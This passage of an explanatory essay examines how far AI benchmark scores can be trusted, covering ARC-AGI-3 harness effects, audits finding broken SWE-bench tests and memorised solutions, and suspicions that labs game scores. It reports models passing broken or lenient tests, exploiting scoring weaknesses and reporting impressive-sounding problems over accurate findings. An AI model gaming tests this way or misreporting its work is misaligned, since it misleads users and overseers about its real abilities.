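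Anyone who tests a model is therefore also testing a harness and a set of settings, and usually knows only the model's name. Any of the three could cause a failure. If Astra loses track of a long task in one app, it might do the same task well in another app that preserves its reasoning.

A success can also mislead if the harness contains human ideas about how to solve the task. Researchers at Duke University built a harness around a few public games, and it raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game. On another game, Opus scored 0.0% with or without it. In his answer to OpenAI, Chollet ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings that any customer can use, provided testers report the settings and the cost. That seems right. The Standard score is better for comparing companies' models, but the Provider Adapter score is a better guide to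 what people can do with Astra.

### Why ARC Prize does not call it AGI

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it could finish a game. Still, ARC Prize wrote that it was not claiming Astra is AGI.

The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games test only a tiny part of that ability. They are small, their rules never change at random, and each has a fixed goal, whereas real problems are often open-ended. The foundation warned at the launch of version 3 that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. It also thinks a future AGI should be able to handle the games with the Standard harness, with which Astra still lost more than a third of the points.

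OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, which the games don't test. In late October, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* gave no newer ARC-AGI-3 record and noted that OpenAI had reported no result for Astra on GDPval, a set of professional tasks written by experts.

The rapid rise in scores on version 3 is better evidence about transformative AI than the result on any single game. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a rise within a year had probability 0.6 if transformative AI was near and 0.3 if it was far. The likelihood ratio would be 2, which would raise a 30% belief that transformative AI is near to 46%. But if companies can quickly master any format they choose to train for, the probabilities might be 0.9 and 0.8, and the same belief would rise only to about 33%.

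### Faulty tests and leaked solutions

Coding benchmarks are closer to real work, but many take their tasks from public code, which AI companies also use for training. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, a model gets a bug report or feature request, along with the project's code from before the issue was resolved, and must write the change. The model succeeds if its change passes automated tests that it can't see.

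By early 2026 progress on the benchmark had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem was impossible to pass without naming a new function "get_annotation", a name the description never mentioned.
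- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.
- The other 5.1% had various faults.

The 59.4% applies only to these hard problems, so it amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. If no model could pass those without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be about 84%, barely above the best score at the time. The slowdown in scores may therefore have reflected the benchmark's ceiling rather than a stall in AI progress.

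Some models did have prior knowledge of the problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added about six percentage points to its score, as much as the whole improvement over those six months. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem. All three could reproduce some solutions or descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a problem's description and fix when given only the problem's identification number. OpenAI gave examples but not the share of problems that each model had memorized. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, which Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels "Flawed".

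OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an AI-assisted review found 27.4% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks broken, and human engineers found 34.1% broken. Yet the best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks were broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. This is possible partly because some tests checked too little and let incomplete solutions pass. That was the fault engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the tasks.

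### Whether laboratories game their scores

Valentine (2025) made a broader charge in a LessWrong post, *Recent AI model progress feels mostly like bullshit*. His company had been using AI to find security holes in large code bases since mid-2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet brought an immediate improvement. The next two versions of Claude helped only a little and OpenAI's reasoning models not at all, although benchmark scores kept rising. Other founders of AI companies told him similar stories.

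Valentine thought cheating was probably part of the explanation. Companies gain investment and prestige from high scores, and he wrote that nobody had been sued for training on a test and then reporting the result. He also suspected that benchmarks measured the wrong thing, since most resemble exams, and that models tended to report impressive-sounding problems rather than confirm that code was fine.

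One reply cited Kagi, a search company that tests models on its own unpublished questions. Kagi's ranking in February 2025 looked much like the public ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 53% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 44%, so the newer model did better even on questions whose answers it was unlikely to have seen. Another reader objected that Kagi reveals its questions to AI companies whenever it runs the test. That is true, but Kagi doesn't reveal the answers, which would be much more useful for cheating.

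A Google DeepMind employee who had looked into the matter wrote that the company works hard to keep test data out of training. He conceded that it tries to improve its scores on well-known benchmarks and probably overfits to them somewhat, as others do.

Kagi's results are good evidence that the gains were not all memorised answers. They don't resolve Valentine's complaint about usefulness, because Kagi's published examples are also short, self-contained puzzles. METR's trial, mostly from the same months, supports his complaint. However, another security engineer in the discussion said that his team had not yet seriously adapted its prompts to OpenAI's reasoning models, so poor prompting may explain some of the disappointment. A later comment called the situation "completely different", because OpenAI's newest coding models were finding remarkable vulnerabilities.

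Private tests don't always dispel the suspicion that companies train for a benchmark, though. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* noted that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3's format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved far less over Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on similar games, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. As with the pelican drawings, such training wouldn't require leaked questions.

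Companies also choose which scores to advertise. Goedecke is fairly confident that large AI companies don't release a model until they can point to some tests where it beats its competitors. The scores in a launch announcement may therefore be as selective as a screenshot of a chatbot's worst answer.

### What a benchmark needs to beat a spot check

The first requirement is enough items. Someone who tried Opus 4.6 with the Duke harness on a single game could have seen 97.1% or 0.0%. Fifty-five secret games, the number in the set for commercial models, give a much steadier result. If we treat them as a random sample of possible games, the margin of error for Astra's Standard score is at most:

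> 1.96 × √(0.627 × 0.373 / 55) ≈ 0.13

That is 13 percentage points either way, so the gap between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be luck. A gap of three or four points between two models could easily be luck, though. Measuring how much a model's own results vary also requires repeated runs on the same games.

Someone also has to check the answers, including those that passed the tests. OpenAI's first audit covered only problems that o3 often failed, so it was poorly suited to finding tests that were too lenient. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an analysis showing that it was possible to score 100% on several major benchmarks without solving any tasks, usually by exploiting weaknesses in the scoring.

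A human baseline should show how well people perform, not just that the tasks are possible. Romero wrote that people reliably score above 90% on ARC-AGI-3. But OpenAI estimated from the foundation's records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, and the secret ones are harder for people too. If that estimate is right, Astra with the Standard harness was probably already better than the average tester. Readers couldn't tell this from the statement that humans can solve 100% of the games.

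Finally, the test items have to stay hidden, which is difficult with the strongest models because they run on their developers' servers. Each test of Astra sent the contents of the 55 games to OpenAI. The foundation reserves another 55 games for its competition and shares them with very few partners, but it can keep them off those servers only by not testing models like Astra on them.
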